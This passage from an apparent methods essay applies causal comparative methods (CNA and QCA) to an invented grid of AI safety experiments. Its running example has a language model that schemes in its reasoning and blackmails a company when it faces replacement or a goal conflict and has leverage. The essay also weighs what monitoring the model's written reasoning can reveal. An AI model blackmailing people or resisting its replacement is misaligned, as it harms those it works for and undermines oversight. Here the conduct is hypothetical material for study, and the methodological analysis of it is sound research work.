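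CNA's developers count a formula as correct if it is a submodel of the true one, which means only that it contains no false causal claim. De Souter and Baumgartner give the example of a lamp that is on when switches A and C are in the same position, or when switch D is up. From nine cases, two of them erroneous, CNA infers C + D. They call this correct but incomplete, because C and D belong to separate causes of the light. But C + D wrongly predicts that the lamp is on when C is up and the other two switches are down. By the same standard, G + T would be a correct formula for the invented grid, even though the model almost never blackmails without leverage. A safety researcher therefore needs more than a correct formula to predict when a model will misbehave.

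### Robustness across thresholds

Analysts need a way to choose the thresholds, since the result depends on them. High thresholds encourage overfitting because CNA has to add factors to account for what may be noise, while low thresholds produce short formulas that leave out much of the structure.

Parkkinen and Baumgartner run the analysis with many pairs of thresholds rather than choosing one. According to Baumgartner and Ambühl's guide, the software tries every combination of consistency and coverage thresholds between .7 and 1, at regular steps, and collects all the formulas it finds. It then scores each formula by how many of the others are submodels of it or contain it as a submodel. The formula with the highest score shares the most causal claims with the rest.

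For the invented grid, steps of .05 give 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of thresholds. CNA returns a formula only for the 12 pairs with a consistency threshold of .70 or .75 and a coverage threshold of .95 or less. All 12 give the same formula, G\*L + T\*L. In a messier grid, some pairs might give G\*L, others G\*L + T\*L, and one an unrelated combination that passed by chance. The unrelated combination would get a low score.

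A high score means a formula doesn't depend much on the choice of thresholds. The formula could still result from a peculiarity of the data, because all the analyses use the same runs.

### Chains and several outcomes

QCA explains one outcome at a time and assumes that the factors don't cause one another. CNA can analyze several outcomes together, including outcomes that cause other outcomes. This could be useful for studying language models that write out their reasoning before they act.

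Suppose the experimenter also records whether the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive or pressure the company (R). To keep things simple, suppose there are no exceptions: the model writes such a plan whenever it has a goal conflict or faces a threat, and it blackmails (B) whenever it has both a plan and leverage. CNA searches for a formula for each outcome and then joins the results:

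(G + T ↔ R) \* (R\*L ↔ B)

In words, either motive leads the model to scheme in its reasoning, and this scheming leads to blackmail if the model also has leverage. The analyst can specify that the scheming comes after the scenario's features and before the blackmail, so the software excludes formulas in which the blackmail causes the scheming.

If R were a fourth factor in a QCA of blackmail, only 8 of the 16 possible combinations would occur, because the model plans exactly when it has a motive. Baumgartner's *Detecting Causal Chains in Small-N Data* shows why this is a problem for QCA, whose rule for shortening formulas needs pairs of combinations that differ in only one factor. Here, many of those pairs are missing a combination, so the analyst can either leave the formula too long or make up results for combinations that can't occur. CNA shortens a combination whenever no case contradicts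 the shorter version, so to shorten one to R and L, it only has to check that no run has R and L without blackmail.

Baumgartner's example uses an invented set of countries, none of which combines strong unions with weak left parties. In CNA, this gap can be interpreted as a sign that strong unions produce strong left parties, which in turn produce generous welfare states. That interpretation is right only if the missing kind of country is impossible, not just absent from the sample, and data on existing countries can't show which is true. A scenario grid gives better evidence because the experimenter has run all eight combinations of G, T and L many times. If scheming never appears in the reasoning without a motive, the reason can't be that the combination was left untested.

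There is a further difficulty that a complete grid doesn't remove. Because R occurs exactly when G + T does, we can replace one with the other in the formula for blackmail:

(G + T ↔ R) \* (G\*L + T\*L ↔ B)

This fits the same data perfectly, but here the motives cause both the reasoning and the blackmail, and the reasoning doesn't affect what the model does. Baumgartner and Falk point out that every deterministic chain has a counterpart like this, in which a common cause replaces the middle link. They suggest adding factors to see whether the link between the middle step and the final outcome remains.

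In this case, the experimenter could add versions of the scenario where the model must act without writing any reasoning first. If it no longer blackmails despite having a motive and leverage, the written reasoning was part of the cause, but if it blackmails as before, the reasoning was a by-product. Observing the reasoning in ordinary runs can't reveal this difference, which matters to anyone hoping to prevent misbehavior by monitoring or changing what models write before they act.

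Real data would have exceptions at both links, so CNA has an additional measure for chains, called coherence. It is the number of cases that fit all the component formulas divided by the number that fit at least one. A run in which the model plans against the company and has leverage but doesn't blackmail fits the formula for R but not the one for B, so it lowers coherence.

### Objections to the theory

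The old objection that regularity theories confuse causes with things that merely go together doesn't end with the Manchester hooters. Baumgartner and Falk found a case that minimal necessity doesn't solve. A city gets power from a wind farm, which needs wind, and from a nuclear plant, which doesn't. An alarm sounds if either is out of operation. This gives two causal formulas:

- The city has power if and only if the nuclear plant is operating, or the wind farm is operating and there is wind.
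- The alarm sounds if and only if the wind farm or the nuclear plant is out of operation.

But a third formula is also true: the nuclear plant is operating if and only if the alarm is silent, or the city has power while the wind farm is out of operation. This formula has no redundant parts, so earlier versions of the theory wrongly counted the alarm and the power supply as causes of the plant's operation. Baumgartner and Falk generated causal structures at random, and about 35 percent of the structures produced formulas with the same problem.

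They solve this by removing redundant formulas as well as redundant parts of formulas. The third formula follows logically from the first two, so it is redundant. Neither of the first two follows from the other formulas, so both have to stay. CNA does this check when it joins formulas for several outcomes.

The answer works only if the analysis includes the right factors. If we leave out the wind, we can no longer explain when the city has power, and we can't rule out the backwards formula for the nuclear plant. The answer also depends on effects having more than one possible cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a single combination is both necessary and sufficient for an effect, the regularity is the same in both directions and can't show which is the cause. Baumgartner and Falk assume that the world is complex enough for such ambiguities to disappear once we consider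 more factors. In a scenario grid, we need something like this assumption for anything the model does along the way, including its reasoning, but not for the features that the experimenter controls, because blackmail can't change a scenario written beforehand.

Another objection is that causes may only make their effects more likely. Baumgartner and Falk defend their theory as a foundation for methods such as QCA and CNA. They don't try to prove that causation is deterministic, and they say they aren't offering the only or ultimate truth about causation. Their defense is reasonable if the methods work, but it doesn't give someone who doubts determinism a reason to accept determinism.

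The random draws that select a language model's words usually come from a deterministic computer program, so every act of blackmail by a model arguably has a complete cause. That cause would include the particular numbers drawn in that run, which a formula about goal conflicts, threats and leverage can't capture.

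## When some combinations were never run

Running all eight cells of the invented grid at 100 runs per cell takes 800 runs, and each added factor doubles that number. Six factors need 64 cells and 6,400 runs, and ten factors need 1,024 cells and 102,400 runs. Many researchers can't do that many if each run is a long trajectory, so they run only some of the cells.

Some cells also describe incoherent scenarios. If one factor is the threat of replacement and another is a deadline for that replacement, no scenario can have the deadline without the threat, which rules out a quarter of the cells. The experimenter can avoid this by merging the two into one factor with three values: no threat, a threat without a deadline, and a threat with a deadline.

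Social scientists also encounter missing combinations in observational data, which QCA users call limited diversity. Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, gives three reasons for it. A combination may be logically impossible, the sample may be too small, or the conditions may influence one another. For example, educated parents tend to end up in a higher social class. The last reason doesn't apply to factors the experimenter sets independently.

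### Five cells out of eight

Suppose the experimenter runs one scenario with none of the features and includes leverage in all the others. Then no motive is tested without leverage.

| Cell (G, T, L) | Blackmail rate | Code at a cut-off of .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | .00 | 0 |
| 001 | .04 | 0 |
| 101 | .70 | 1 |
| 011 | .75 | 1 |
| 111 | .92 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 110 | never run | ? |

QCA's complex solution, also called the conservative solution, merges only cells that have actual runs. The same three cells are coded 1 as in the full grid, so they merge to the same formula, G\*L + T\*L. Dropping leverage from G\*L would require coding cells 100 and 110 as 1, which this solution doesn't allow because they have no runs. Ragin and Sonnett explain in *Between Complexity and Parsimony* (2004) that the analyst also leaves out the missing cells when analyzing the absence of the outcome. Here that analysis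 gives g\*t, from cells 000 and 001. The three missing cells fall under neither formula, so the complex solution makes no prediction about them.

The parsimonious solution counts a missing cell as 1 wherever that makes the formula shorter. If cells 100 and 110 count as 1, all four cells with a goal conflict are 1, and they merge to G. If 010 and 110 count as 1, the four cells with a threat merge to T. The formula is G + T. It can't shrink to L because cell 001 has a 0. This solution assumes that the model would blackmail in all three missing cells, but the full grid shows that it almost never does.

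For the intermediate solution, the analyst states in advance whether each factor should promote the outcome when present or when absent. The software then uses only the assumptions that agree with these expectations, called easy counterfactuals by Ragin. If the analyst expects leverage to promote blackmail, one easy counterfactual is that a model which blackmails without leverage would also do so with it. Dropping leverage from G\*L requires the opposite assumption, that a model which blackmails with leverage would still do so without it. That is a difficult counterfactual, so leverage stays and the formula is again G\*L + T\*L. Leverage would also stay if the analyst had no expectation about it.

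The intermediate solution often lies between the other two. In one of Ragin's examples with four factors, the complex solution is A\*B\*c and the parsimonious solution is A. If every factor is expected to promote the outcome when present, the analyst can drop c, because adding C shouldn't prevent the outcome. The analyst still has to keep B, so the intermediate solution is A\*B.

CNA returns G + T from the five cells that were run, without assuming anything about the other three. With the consistency and coverage thresholds both at .75, the goal conflict (G) passes alone with a consistency of .81, and the threat (T) passes alone with .835, so CNA never tests G\*L or T\*L. G + T has a consistency of .79 and a coverage of .98.

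Every run with a goal conflict now also has leverage, so G and G\*L describe the same 200 runs and score the same on every measure of fit. The five cells also contain no difference-making pair for leverage, because the only two that differ in leverage alone are 000 and 001, and blackmail is rare in both.

G\*L + T\*L, read causally, implies that leverage is a cause of blackmail. That is true in the full grid, but we can't infer it from the five cells alone. A different model that blackmails whenever it has a motive, with or without leverage, could produce the same five rates. The complex solution would still be G\*L + T\*L, even though leverage would not be a cause.

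G + T is true but incomplete by the standard of CNA's developers, because it leaves open whether either motive needs something else to work. It is badly wrong as a prediction, because it implies a high blackmail rate in cell 100, where the actual rate is .01.

### The dispute over parsimony

Ragin and Sonnett discuss an invented set of 19 countries with the same kind of gap. Six have strong unions, a strong left party and a generous welfare state. Eight have strong unions but no strong left party, five have neither, and none of these 13 countries has a generous welfare state. No country combines a strong left party with weak unions. The parsimonious solution is that a strong left party is enough for a generous welfare state, while the complex solution also requires strong unions.

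Which formula is right depends on what would happen in the missing kind of country. Ragin and Sonnett argue that researchers who prefer the short formula have to defend the assumption behind it, and that many would find that assumption implausible here because every known generous welfare state has strong unions. Engineers who design switching circuits call input combinations that never occur "don't cares", and assign them whichever output makes the circuit simpler. Ragin and Sonnett object to treating missing countries this way automatically, because social researchers care what the outcome would be.

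Baumgartner replies in *Parsimony and Causality* that parsimony isn't a matter of taste, because a formula with redundant parts can't be read causally. He tests this on an invented causal structure. A high share of native population causes both strong left parties and a high level of education. Strong unions also cause strong left parties, and a high gross national product also causes a high level of education. Only 8 of the 16 combinations of the four factors other than education can occur, and the researcher has observed all eight without error. The parsimonious solution for education correctly names native population and national product. The complex solution also includes unions and left parties, neither of which affects education. An intermediate solution is correct only if the researcher makes every assumption behind the parsimonious one. Thiem (2022), in *Beyond the Facts*, similarly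 reports that complex and intermediate solutions often contain causal errors even under otherwise ideal conditions.

This is a strong argument against reading every factor in a complex solution as a cause. But Baumgartner agrees with the defenders of intermediate solutions that how QCA reaches the short formula is troubling. In this example, it requires assumed results for countries with a large native population and weak left parties, a combination that the causal structure makes impossible. Schneider and Wagemann, who defend intermediate solutions, describe a study of sex, pregnancy and thrombosis in which the parsimonious solution requires an assumed result for pregnant men.

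Baumgartner blames QCA's rule for shortening formulas. CNA's rule uses only the observed cases, so the calculation doesn't require results for impossible cases such as pregnant men. But a researcher who uses CNA's formula G + T to predict blackmail in cell 100 is still assuming a result for a combination that was never run, and Ragin and Sonnett wanted researchers to defend such assumptions.

Dușa (2022), in *Critical Tension*, describes sufficiency and parsimony as requirements in tension, and thinks the best solution accommodates both. According to Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, Dușa wants each combination in a formula to guarantee the outcome and therefore favors intermediate solutions. Baumgartner objects that a handful of factors can't guarantee any outcome in a complex world. For example, in January 2020 everything that the best economic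 models required for global growth was in place, but the pandemic prevented that growth.

Baumgartner proposes a weaker standard that only requires a combination to be sufficient in ideal data, where every combination that can occur is present and nothing outside the analysis interferes. If we again read the high rates in the full grid as "yes", G\*L and T\*L meet this standard, but G and T don't, because the model doesn't blackmail in cells 100 and 010. The longer formula is therefore the better recipe for blackmail in this case, even though the five cells don't justify calling leverage a cause.

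Much of the dispute comes from two different aims. Baumgartner describes one camp as wanting formulas that contain only true causes, even if the combinations aren't sufficient, and the other as wanting sufficient combinations, even if some of their parts aren't causes. A safety researcher may want to know both which features contribute to blackmail and when to expect it. G + T is the safer formula for identifying the contributing features, but neither formula reliably predicts blackmail in the combinations that were never run. It would be especially risky to read G\*L + T\*L as evidence that the model is harmless without leverage, because nobody has tested it with a motive and no leverage.

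Intermediate solutions are only as reliable as the expectations used to derive them, and Glaesser points out that these usually assume a factor works in the same direction whatever the other factors are. This assumption fails in the earlier example, where a model blackmails only when it has exactly one motive, because two at once look like a test. Adding a threat promotes blackmail if there is no goal conflict but can prevent it if there is one. An experimenter studying a new language model may have little basis for ruling out such reversals.

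Some researchers don't think one solution is always best. According to COMPASSS's *Special issue of Quality & Quantity on QCA and causation* (2021), Alamos-Concha and colleagues find the complex solution most suitable when researchers combine QCA with a close study of mechanisms in individual cases. Haesebrouck (2023), in *Relevant, Irrelevant, or Ambiguous?*, recommends interpreting the solutions together. Haesebrouck argues that the parsimonious solution can identify causally relevant factors and the complex solution can identify factors that are irrelevant in a particular context.

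This works well for the five cells. The goal conflict and the threat are in the parsimonious solution, so both are relevant. In the complex solution, G\*L leaves out the threat and T\*L leaves out the goal conflict, so neither motive is needed when the other is present with leverage. Leverage is in the complex solution but not the parsimonious one, so its role is unsettled.

### Running the missing cells

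Ragin and Sonnett developed their approach for researchers who can't create the cases they are missing, such as a country with a strong left party and weak unions. A safety researcher can create a missing case, for example by removing the compromising email from the inbox and running the scenario again.

Running two of the three missing cells, 100 and 010, is enough to show what leverage does. This takes 200 runs and gives rates of .01 and .02, respectively. Cells 100 and 101 form a difference-making pair for leverage, as do 010 and 011. The consistency of G falls from .81 to .54 and that of T from .835 to .56, so neither passes CNA's threshold any longer. CNA and all three QCA solutions now give G\*L + T\*L.

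Cell 110 still hasn't been run, so both motives together might lead to blackmail without leverage. Another 100 runs, in that cell, would rule this out if the blackmail rate were .03.

The choice of cells affects which formulas QCA can rule out. If the experimenter had run only cell 110, the comparison with 111 would have shown that leverage makes a difference when both motives are present. But QCA would have found three equally short formulas: G\*L + T\*L, G\*L + g\*T, and T\*L + G\*t. They differ in whether each motive needs leverage when it is the only motive, which cells 100 and 010 test.

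A researcher with an incomplete grid can compare the complex and parsimonious solutions to decide which cells to run next. The parsimonious solution depends on untested assumptions about the missing cells that it covers and the complex solution doesn't. In the example, these cells are 100, 010 and 110. With ten factors there may be hundreds of them, which is a good reason to choose the first cells carefully.

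### Choosing cells in advance

A fractional factorial design is a balanced part of the full grid. Each factor is present in half of the chosen cells, and the four combinations of any two factors appear equally often. With three factors, the two halves of the grid that are balanced in this way are the cells with an odd number of factors present (100, 010, 001 and 111) and the cells with an even number (000, 110, 101 and 011).

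Each half takes 400 runs instead of 800, but the two halves lead to very different conclusions about the invented grid. The table shows the average blackmail rate with each factor minus the average rate without it, in percentage points.

| Factor | Odd half | Even half | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 43.5 | −1 | 21 |
| Threat of replacement | 44.5 | 4 | 24 |
| Leverage | 46.5 | 71 | 59 |

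All three factors seem to matter about equally in the odd half, but only leverage seems to matter in the even half. The results differ because each half mixes the effect of each factor with the interaction of the other two, which statisticians call aliasing. In the odd half, the goal conflict is present exactly when the threat and leverage are both present or both absent, so its effect can't be distinguished from the effect of those two matching. In the even half, the goal conflict is present exactly when the other two don't match, so the same interaction cancels its effect.

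Boolean methods can't recover the missing information either. In the odd half, only cell 111 has a high rate, and G\*T, G\*L and T\*L explain it equally well. CNA returns all three, including G\*T, although the two motives don't lead to blackmail without leverage. In the even half, the parsimonious solution at a cut-off of .5 is just L.

Larger designs can avoid the worst of this confusion. For ten factors, a standard 128-cell design separates the effects of single factors and pairs from one another, and confuses pairs only with interactions of three or more factors. It takes 12,800 runs instead of 102,400. Experimenters usually justify such designs by assuming that interactions of three or more factors are small. That assumption is hard to defend when looking for conjunctive causes, because a model might blackmail only when it has a goal conflict, leverage and a deadline.

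Covering arrays use even fewer cells. A covering array of strength two contains every combination of values for every pair of factors at least once, but not necessarily equally often. Software testers use these arrays to find faults that occur only when two settings coincide. Six cells are enough for ten factors that are each present or absent. In one cell, all ten factors are absent. Each factor is present in three of the other five cells, with a different set of three for each factor. There are exactly ten such sets, and any two overlap, so every pair of factors occurs together in at least one cell.

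From six cells, an experimenter can learn that some pair of features is dangerous, but not which pair. Suppose the model blackmails exactly when two particular features are both present. Whichever of the 45 possible pairs is responsible, two other pairs would produce the same results in all six cells. The experimenter can then test the three candidates separately in at most two more cells.

That is eight cells instead of 1,024, but it works only if there is a single dangerous pair and no other feature can block it. Five of the six cells contain six features, so a feature that makes the scenario look like a test could easily hide the effect. Some sets of three features also never occur together in the six cells. An array that covers every combination of three factors needs 12 cells and leaves more candidates to separate afterwards.

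## When the outcome is a rate

Even with a complete grid, an analyst must decide that a blackmail rate of .70 counts as "yes" and .04 as "no" before getting G\*L + T\*L. Mackie's definitions don't help with that decision, because they describe combinations that always bring about their effect, whereas a language model may misbehave in only some runs of the same prompt.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (The seed fixes the random draws, and the temperature sets how much they matter.) Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13 and 24 percent of the requests got different labels from different seeds. At a temperature of 0, where a model always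 picks its most probable next word, 5 to 12 percent did. Larsen attributes this to inconsistent labeling and, probably, rounding differences in the hardware. An experimenter therefore can't rely on a temperature of 0 to make a model deterministic, and it is the wrong setting if people use the model at a higher one.

### The seed as a hidden cause

A determinist can reply that every run has a complete cause, part of which nobody recorded. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes how VanderWeele and Robins write this down. They add a random variable to each sufficient combination, which states whether that combination really is sufficient on a given occasion. For the invented grid, leaving aside the few cases of blackmail without leverage, this gives

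G\*L\*R₁ + T\*L\*R₂ + L\*R₃ ↔ blackmail

where R₁ is true in about 69 percent of runs, R₂ in 74 percent and R₃ in 4 percent. R₃ stands for whatever makes the model blackmail when it has leverage but no motive.

Suppose the seed determined all three variables independently, and in the same way in every cell. Each seed would then give a deterministic model with its own formula. About 49 percent of seeds would give G\*L + T\*L, 22 percent T\*L alone, 17 percent G\*L alone and 4 percent L. With the remaining 8 percent, the model would never blackmail. This supposition only illustrates the rates. Changing the prompt changes the probability of every word, so there is little reason to expect a given seed to have the same effect in two different cells.

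Determinism still holds, but the hidden causes change with every run, which violates CNA's assumption of a homogeneous background. Without that assumption, there is no guarantee that at least one of CNA's formulas is true. The violation is mild in a scenario grid, because the experimenter draws a fresh seed for every run in every cell. The seed can therefore correlate with a factor only by chance, and more runs make that less likely. In data on countries, by contrast, a hidden cause may be more common among rich countries, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of wealth.

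A bigger problem is that the consistency threshold excludes causes that produce misbehavior only some of the time. Baumgartner and Ambühl set it below 1 only to make up for imperfect data, but more runs and better grading won't raise the consistency of G\*L from .81 to 1, because the missing 19 percent is part of how the model behaves. If a model blackmails in 30 percent of runs when it has leverage and a motive, and never otherwise, then leverage and motive together are clearly a conjunctive cause, and the blackmail is a serious safety problem. But neither method would report that cause at a threshold of .75 unless the analyst switched to a measure that adjusts for prevalence.

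The alternative is to give up determinism. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) reviews work on stochastic counterfactuals, in which the answer to "what would have happened otherwise?" is a probability distribution. This suits a model whose outputs are sampled. If we ask what it would have done without the threat, the natural answer is a rate, such as blackmail in 70 of 100 runs. But concepts such as "sufficient cause" then need new or extended definitions, so CNA's theory doesn't carry over unchanged.

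### Runs, cells and fuzzy scores

An analyst has to convert the rates into a form the methods accept. There are four ways to do this: enter every run as a case, code each cell 1 or 0 using a cut-off, enter the rate itself as a fuzzy-set score, or repeat the cut-off coding for a range of cut-offs.

Entering every run keeps the most information. In QCA this makes little difference to the formula, because the truth table turns the runs back into a rate for each cell and compares that rate with the consistency threshold. CNA pools runs across cells, and it returns nothing for the invented grid at a consistency threshold of .80. The joined formula only just misses that threshold, at .79, so the empty result isn't evidence that the factors don't matter. The result also depends on how many runs the experimenter gave each cell. If cell 111 had 200 runs instead of 100, with the same rate of .92, the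 consistency of G\*L + T\*L would rise to 329/400 = .82 and CNA would return it. Experimenters who use this coding should give every cell the same number of runs or weight the cells equally.

Coding each cell 1 or 0 leaves eight rows with no exceptions. At a cut-off of .5, CNA finds G\*L + T\*L even at its strictest settings, with consistency and coverage of 1. These perfect scores reflect the coding rather than the model, since they would be the same if the three high rates were all .51. An analyst who uses a cut-off should therefore report consistency and coverage from the original runs.

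Entering the rate as a fuzzy-set score to avoid the cut-off confuses the degree of blackmail with its frequency. Cell 101 would have a membership of .70 in the set of cells with blackmail. *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells an example by Bezdek, in which someone dying of thirst in the desert is given two bottles. The first is labeled as having a membership of .9 in the set of non-poisonous drinks, so it might hold murky but drinkable water. The second is labeled as having a .9 probability of being safe, so there is one chance in ten that it is poison. Similarly, a membership of .70 in blackmail would suit a model that makes a veiled threat in every run, which is a different problem from a model that makes an explicit threat in seven runs out of ten.

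At first the confusion does no damage to the arithmetic. When the factors are all either present or absent and every cell has equally many runs, fuzzy consistency is just the average rate of the cells concerned. For G\*L it is (.70 + .92)/2 = .81, exactly as before. The trouble starts with anything more elaborate:

- The "direct method" of calibration puts rates on an S-shaped curve. With thresholds of .1, .5 and .9, the rates .70, .75 and .92 become .81, .86 and .96. The consistency of the joined formula goes from .79 to .88, comfortably above .80, although no run has changed.
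- PRI, the correction for cases that belong partly to both an outcome and its absence, lowers the score of G\*L from .81 to .77. But no run contains both blackmail and its absence, so there is nothing to correct.
- Fuzzy "and" takes the lower of two scores. If the model plans against the company in 60 percent of a cell's runs and blackmails in 50 percent, the fuzzy score for doing both is .5. The true share could be anything from .10 to .50, and only the individual runs can settle it.

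An analyst also cannot predict in which direction a switch to fuzzy sets will move the results. Rohlfing (2020) compared crisp and fuzzy consistency for 267 truth-table rows from ten published articles and found no fixed relationship between the two. In a scenario grid, fuzzy scores are appropriate for grading how severe the behavior is in each run. The analyst then has to keep severity separate from frequency, because an average of .70 could mean that the behavior was fully present in 70% of runs or that every run scored .70 for severity.

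### Sweeping the cut-off

An analyst can repeat the analysis at a range of thresholds instead of defending one. *ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a software package that automates this. The user chooses a range of thresholds for the outcome, and the package runs the QCA at each one and lists the formulas with their consistency and coverage. It can also vary the thresholds of one or more conditions, alone or together with the outcome's. In Toyoda's sample data, the formula is X3 + X1\*X2 whether a case needs a score of at least 6 or at least 7 to count as having the outcome. At a threshold of 8, no combination reaches the required consistency of .8.

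Toyoda often sees "hierarchical sufficiency" in such sweeps. As the required level of the outcome rises, fewer combinations suffice, and those that remain need more conditions. Toyoda describes this pattern but doesn't claim that it is a law, and intends the package for exploring data rather than testing whether a single result is robust. Toyoda also advises against sweeping a whole scale without a reason, because each threshold should correspond to a meaningful level, such as 7 or 8 out of 10 for "high" customer satisfaction.

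A higher threshold in that example requires more satisfaction in each case, whereas a higher cut-off in a scenario grid requires the same blackmail to happen more often. Ragin has an example closer to the grid, because it sweeps the threshold over the scores of truth-table rows. He uses a survey of Americans who were young in 1979 to study which of them avoided poverty. The factors are being white (W), being male (M) and coming from an advantaged class background (A), and the respondents who aren't white are Black. Ragin starts with a threshold that only the highest-scoring row meets, then lowers it one row at a time and minimizes the table again at each step.

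| Row added | Consistency with avoiding poverty | Formula so far |
|---|---|---|
| W\*M\*A | .884 | W\*M\*A |
| W\*m\*A | .857 | W\*A |
| w\*M\*A | .794 | W\*A + M\*A |
| W\*M\*a | .786 | W\*A + M\*A + W\*M |
| W\*m\*a | .750 | W + M\*A |
| w\*m\*A | .745 | W + A |
| w\*M\*a | .587 | W + A + M |
| w\*m\*a | .421 | every combination |

The gap between .745 and .587 suggests W + A as the single best formula. Ragin prefers to read the whole sequence because it also shows that white men are the first group to avoid poverty without an advantaged background, and that Black women need a lower threshold than Black men, with or without an advantaged background. The procedure also protects researchers from suspicion that they picked a threshold to suit themselves. Ragin recommends it when there are many cases, most rows are well filled and several thresholds are plausible. A complete scenario grid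 easily meets the first two conditions.

For the invented grid, a cell gets a 1 if its blackmail rate is at or above the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Cells coded 1 | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| .04 | 001, 101, 011, 111 | L |
| .05 to .70 | 101, 011, 111 | G\*L + T\*L |
| .71 to .75 | 011, 111 | T\*L |
| .76 to .92 | 111 | G\*T\*L |
| .93 and above | none | none |

(Below .04, the formula depends on differences of a single run. A cut-off of .03 gives L + G\*T, and .02 gives L + T.)

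The same 800 runs support four different statements about what leads to blackmail. A researcher using QCA's usual standard of .80 would report that the model needs leverage, a goal conflict and a threat all at once. With .75, which is also a standard value, the researcher would report that the goal conflict plays no part. The width of the bands helps somewhat in choosing between the statements, since G\*L + T\*L holds over 65 percentage points and T\*L over only 4. But G\*T\*L holds over 16 points, and it fits Toyoda's pattern of longer combinations at higher levels.

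### Independent routes that look like one joint cause

G\*T\*L correctly predicts that the model blackmails in more than 80 percent of runs only when it has leverage and both motives. As a causal claim, it would mean that the two motives work only together, but the model blackmails at rates of .70 and .75 with just one of them. The motives may still strengthen each other when both are present. We can test this with a more exact version of the earlier calculation, which assumed that the two motives trigger blackmail independently.

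Researchers who build probabilistic models call this arrangement a noisy-or. Several causes can each produce the effect alone, each fails some of the time, and the failures are independent. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), which applies the idea to diseases and their symptoms, writes it as an ordinary "or" with a hidden variable that can switch off each cause, much like R₁ and R₂ above. It also adds a "leak" for causes outside the model. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives the formula for the case where we know the background rate p₀ and the rate pᵢ with each cause alone:

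P = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀)

The symbol Π means we multiply the fractions for all the causes present. Dividing by 1 − p₀ avoids counting the background more than once.

Among the cells with leverage, the background rate is .04, the rate with only the goal conflict is .70 and the rate with only the threat is .75. The expected rate with both is

1 − .96 × (.30/.96) × (.25/.96) = 1 − (.30 × .25)/.96 = .92

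which is the rate in cell 111. The grid gives no reason to believe in a three-way cause. Two separate routes lead to blackmail, and when both are open the model is simply more likely to take at least one of them. Any cut-off between the rate for one route and the rate for two will turn such routes into an apparent conjunction.

Henrion found the same pattern in a model of diseases in apple trees. An expert put the chance of late-season growth at .1 in ordinary conditions, .6 after a warm fall, .8 after late pruning and .9 after both. The noisy-or formula predicts .91 for both. With a cut-off of .85, QCA would report that growth requires a warm fall and late pruning together, although the expert believed that each raises the chance of growth on its own.

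The poverty example may contain the same artifact. If we treat Ragin's scores as rates and the .421 of the lowest row as the background, independent routes predict .92 for advantaged white men, and the actual score is .884. For the three rows with two favorable conditions, they predict .89, .82 and .82, compared with actual scores of .857, .794 and .786. All four actual scores are slightly below the predictions, so W\*M\*A ranks first because advantages add up, with no sign that they reinforce one another. This check is rough because the scores come partly from fuzzy sets and the data come from a survey rather than an experiment. Ragin claims only that the three conditions together offer the best insulation from poverty, which is true whether or not they reinforce one another.

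Toxicologists use the same calculation to judge whether two chemicals interact. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* calls it Bliss independence and gives the example of an organism exposed to two compounds that perhaps attack different vital systems. If the compounds kill fractions a and b of the organisms when used separately, they should kill a + b − ab when used together, and a higher death rate suggests synergy.

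By this measure, goal conflict and leverage are a joint cause. Their separate rates of .01 and .04 give a predicted rate of .05 in cell 101, but the actual rate is .70. For the threat and leverage, the predicted rate is .06 and the actual rate is .75. For the two motives without leverage, the predicted and actual rates are both .03, so the motives don't interact when leverage is absent.

Comparing the actual rate in cell 111 with the expected rate has limits, especially when rates are high. With 100 runs per cell, the difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a weak interaction could go unnoticed. The calculation also assumes that the routes fail independently. If they don't, two separate routes with rates of .70 and .75 could together produce any rate from .75 to 1, which is why formal tests for sufficient-cause interaction require stronger evidence. A milder version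 of the scenario would be more informative. If each motive alone led to blackmail in 30 percent of runs, independent routes would predict a rate of .49 when both motives were present, and even dependent routes could not produce much more than .60. A rate of .95 would then be strong evidence for a three-way cause.

### Too few runs

The analysis so far treats the rates as exact, but each is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Suppose the experimenter does only 10 runs per cell and codes a cell as 1 if the model blackmails in more than half of them. A cell with a true rate of .70 will show 5 or fewer cases of blackmail about 15 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of .75 about 8 percent of the time. If the true rates are those in the invented grid, roughly 22 percent of such experiments will miscode at least one of the three high cells. In most of those, the formula will be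 either T\*L or G\*L, and one of the motives will seem irrelevant.

With 100 runs per cell, the same mistake almost never happens at a cut-off of .5, but it remains common when the cut-off is close to a cell's true rate. At a cut-off of .75, for example, cell 011 gets a 1 about half the time.

Larger grids are more likely to contain a misclassified cell. If each of 64 cells has a 1 percent probability of landing on the wrong side of the cut-off, the probability that at least one does is 47 percent. In QCA, if a cell has a false 1 and none of its neighbors has a 1, it can't merge with anything. It then enters the formula as a combination of all six factors and looks like an unusually intricate conjunctive cause.

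The simplest protection is to report an interval for every cell. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses for proportions, also works for rates close to 0 or 1. With 100 runs per cell, the 95 percent intervals in the invented grid are .02 to .10 for cell 001, .60 to .78 for cell 101, .66 to .82 for cell 011 and .85 to .96 for cell 111. No interval overlaps the range between .10 and .60, so the data clearly support G\*L + T\*L for any cut-off there. Cut-offs from .71 to .75 lie inside the intervals of both 101 and 011, so the data can't support T\*L over G\*L. If a cell had only 10 runs, 7 of them with blackmail, its interval would run from .40 to .89.

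Larsen found that for one of the models, a single answer at a temperature of 1.0 matched the label based on many answers about 90 percent of the time, and three answers matched it about 95 percent of the time. These results suggest that a few answers can show what a model usually does with a request. They don't carry over to a grid, because the analyst needs to know the rate itself and the interesting cells are often the ones where the model's answers vary.

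### Errors by the judge

More runs don't help if whoever grades them makes systematic mistakes. In large experiments the grader is usually another language model, called a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real misbehavior that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the true rate θ and the recorded rate p:

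p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

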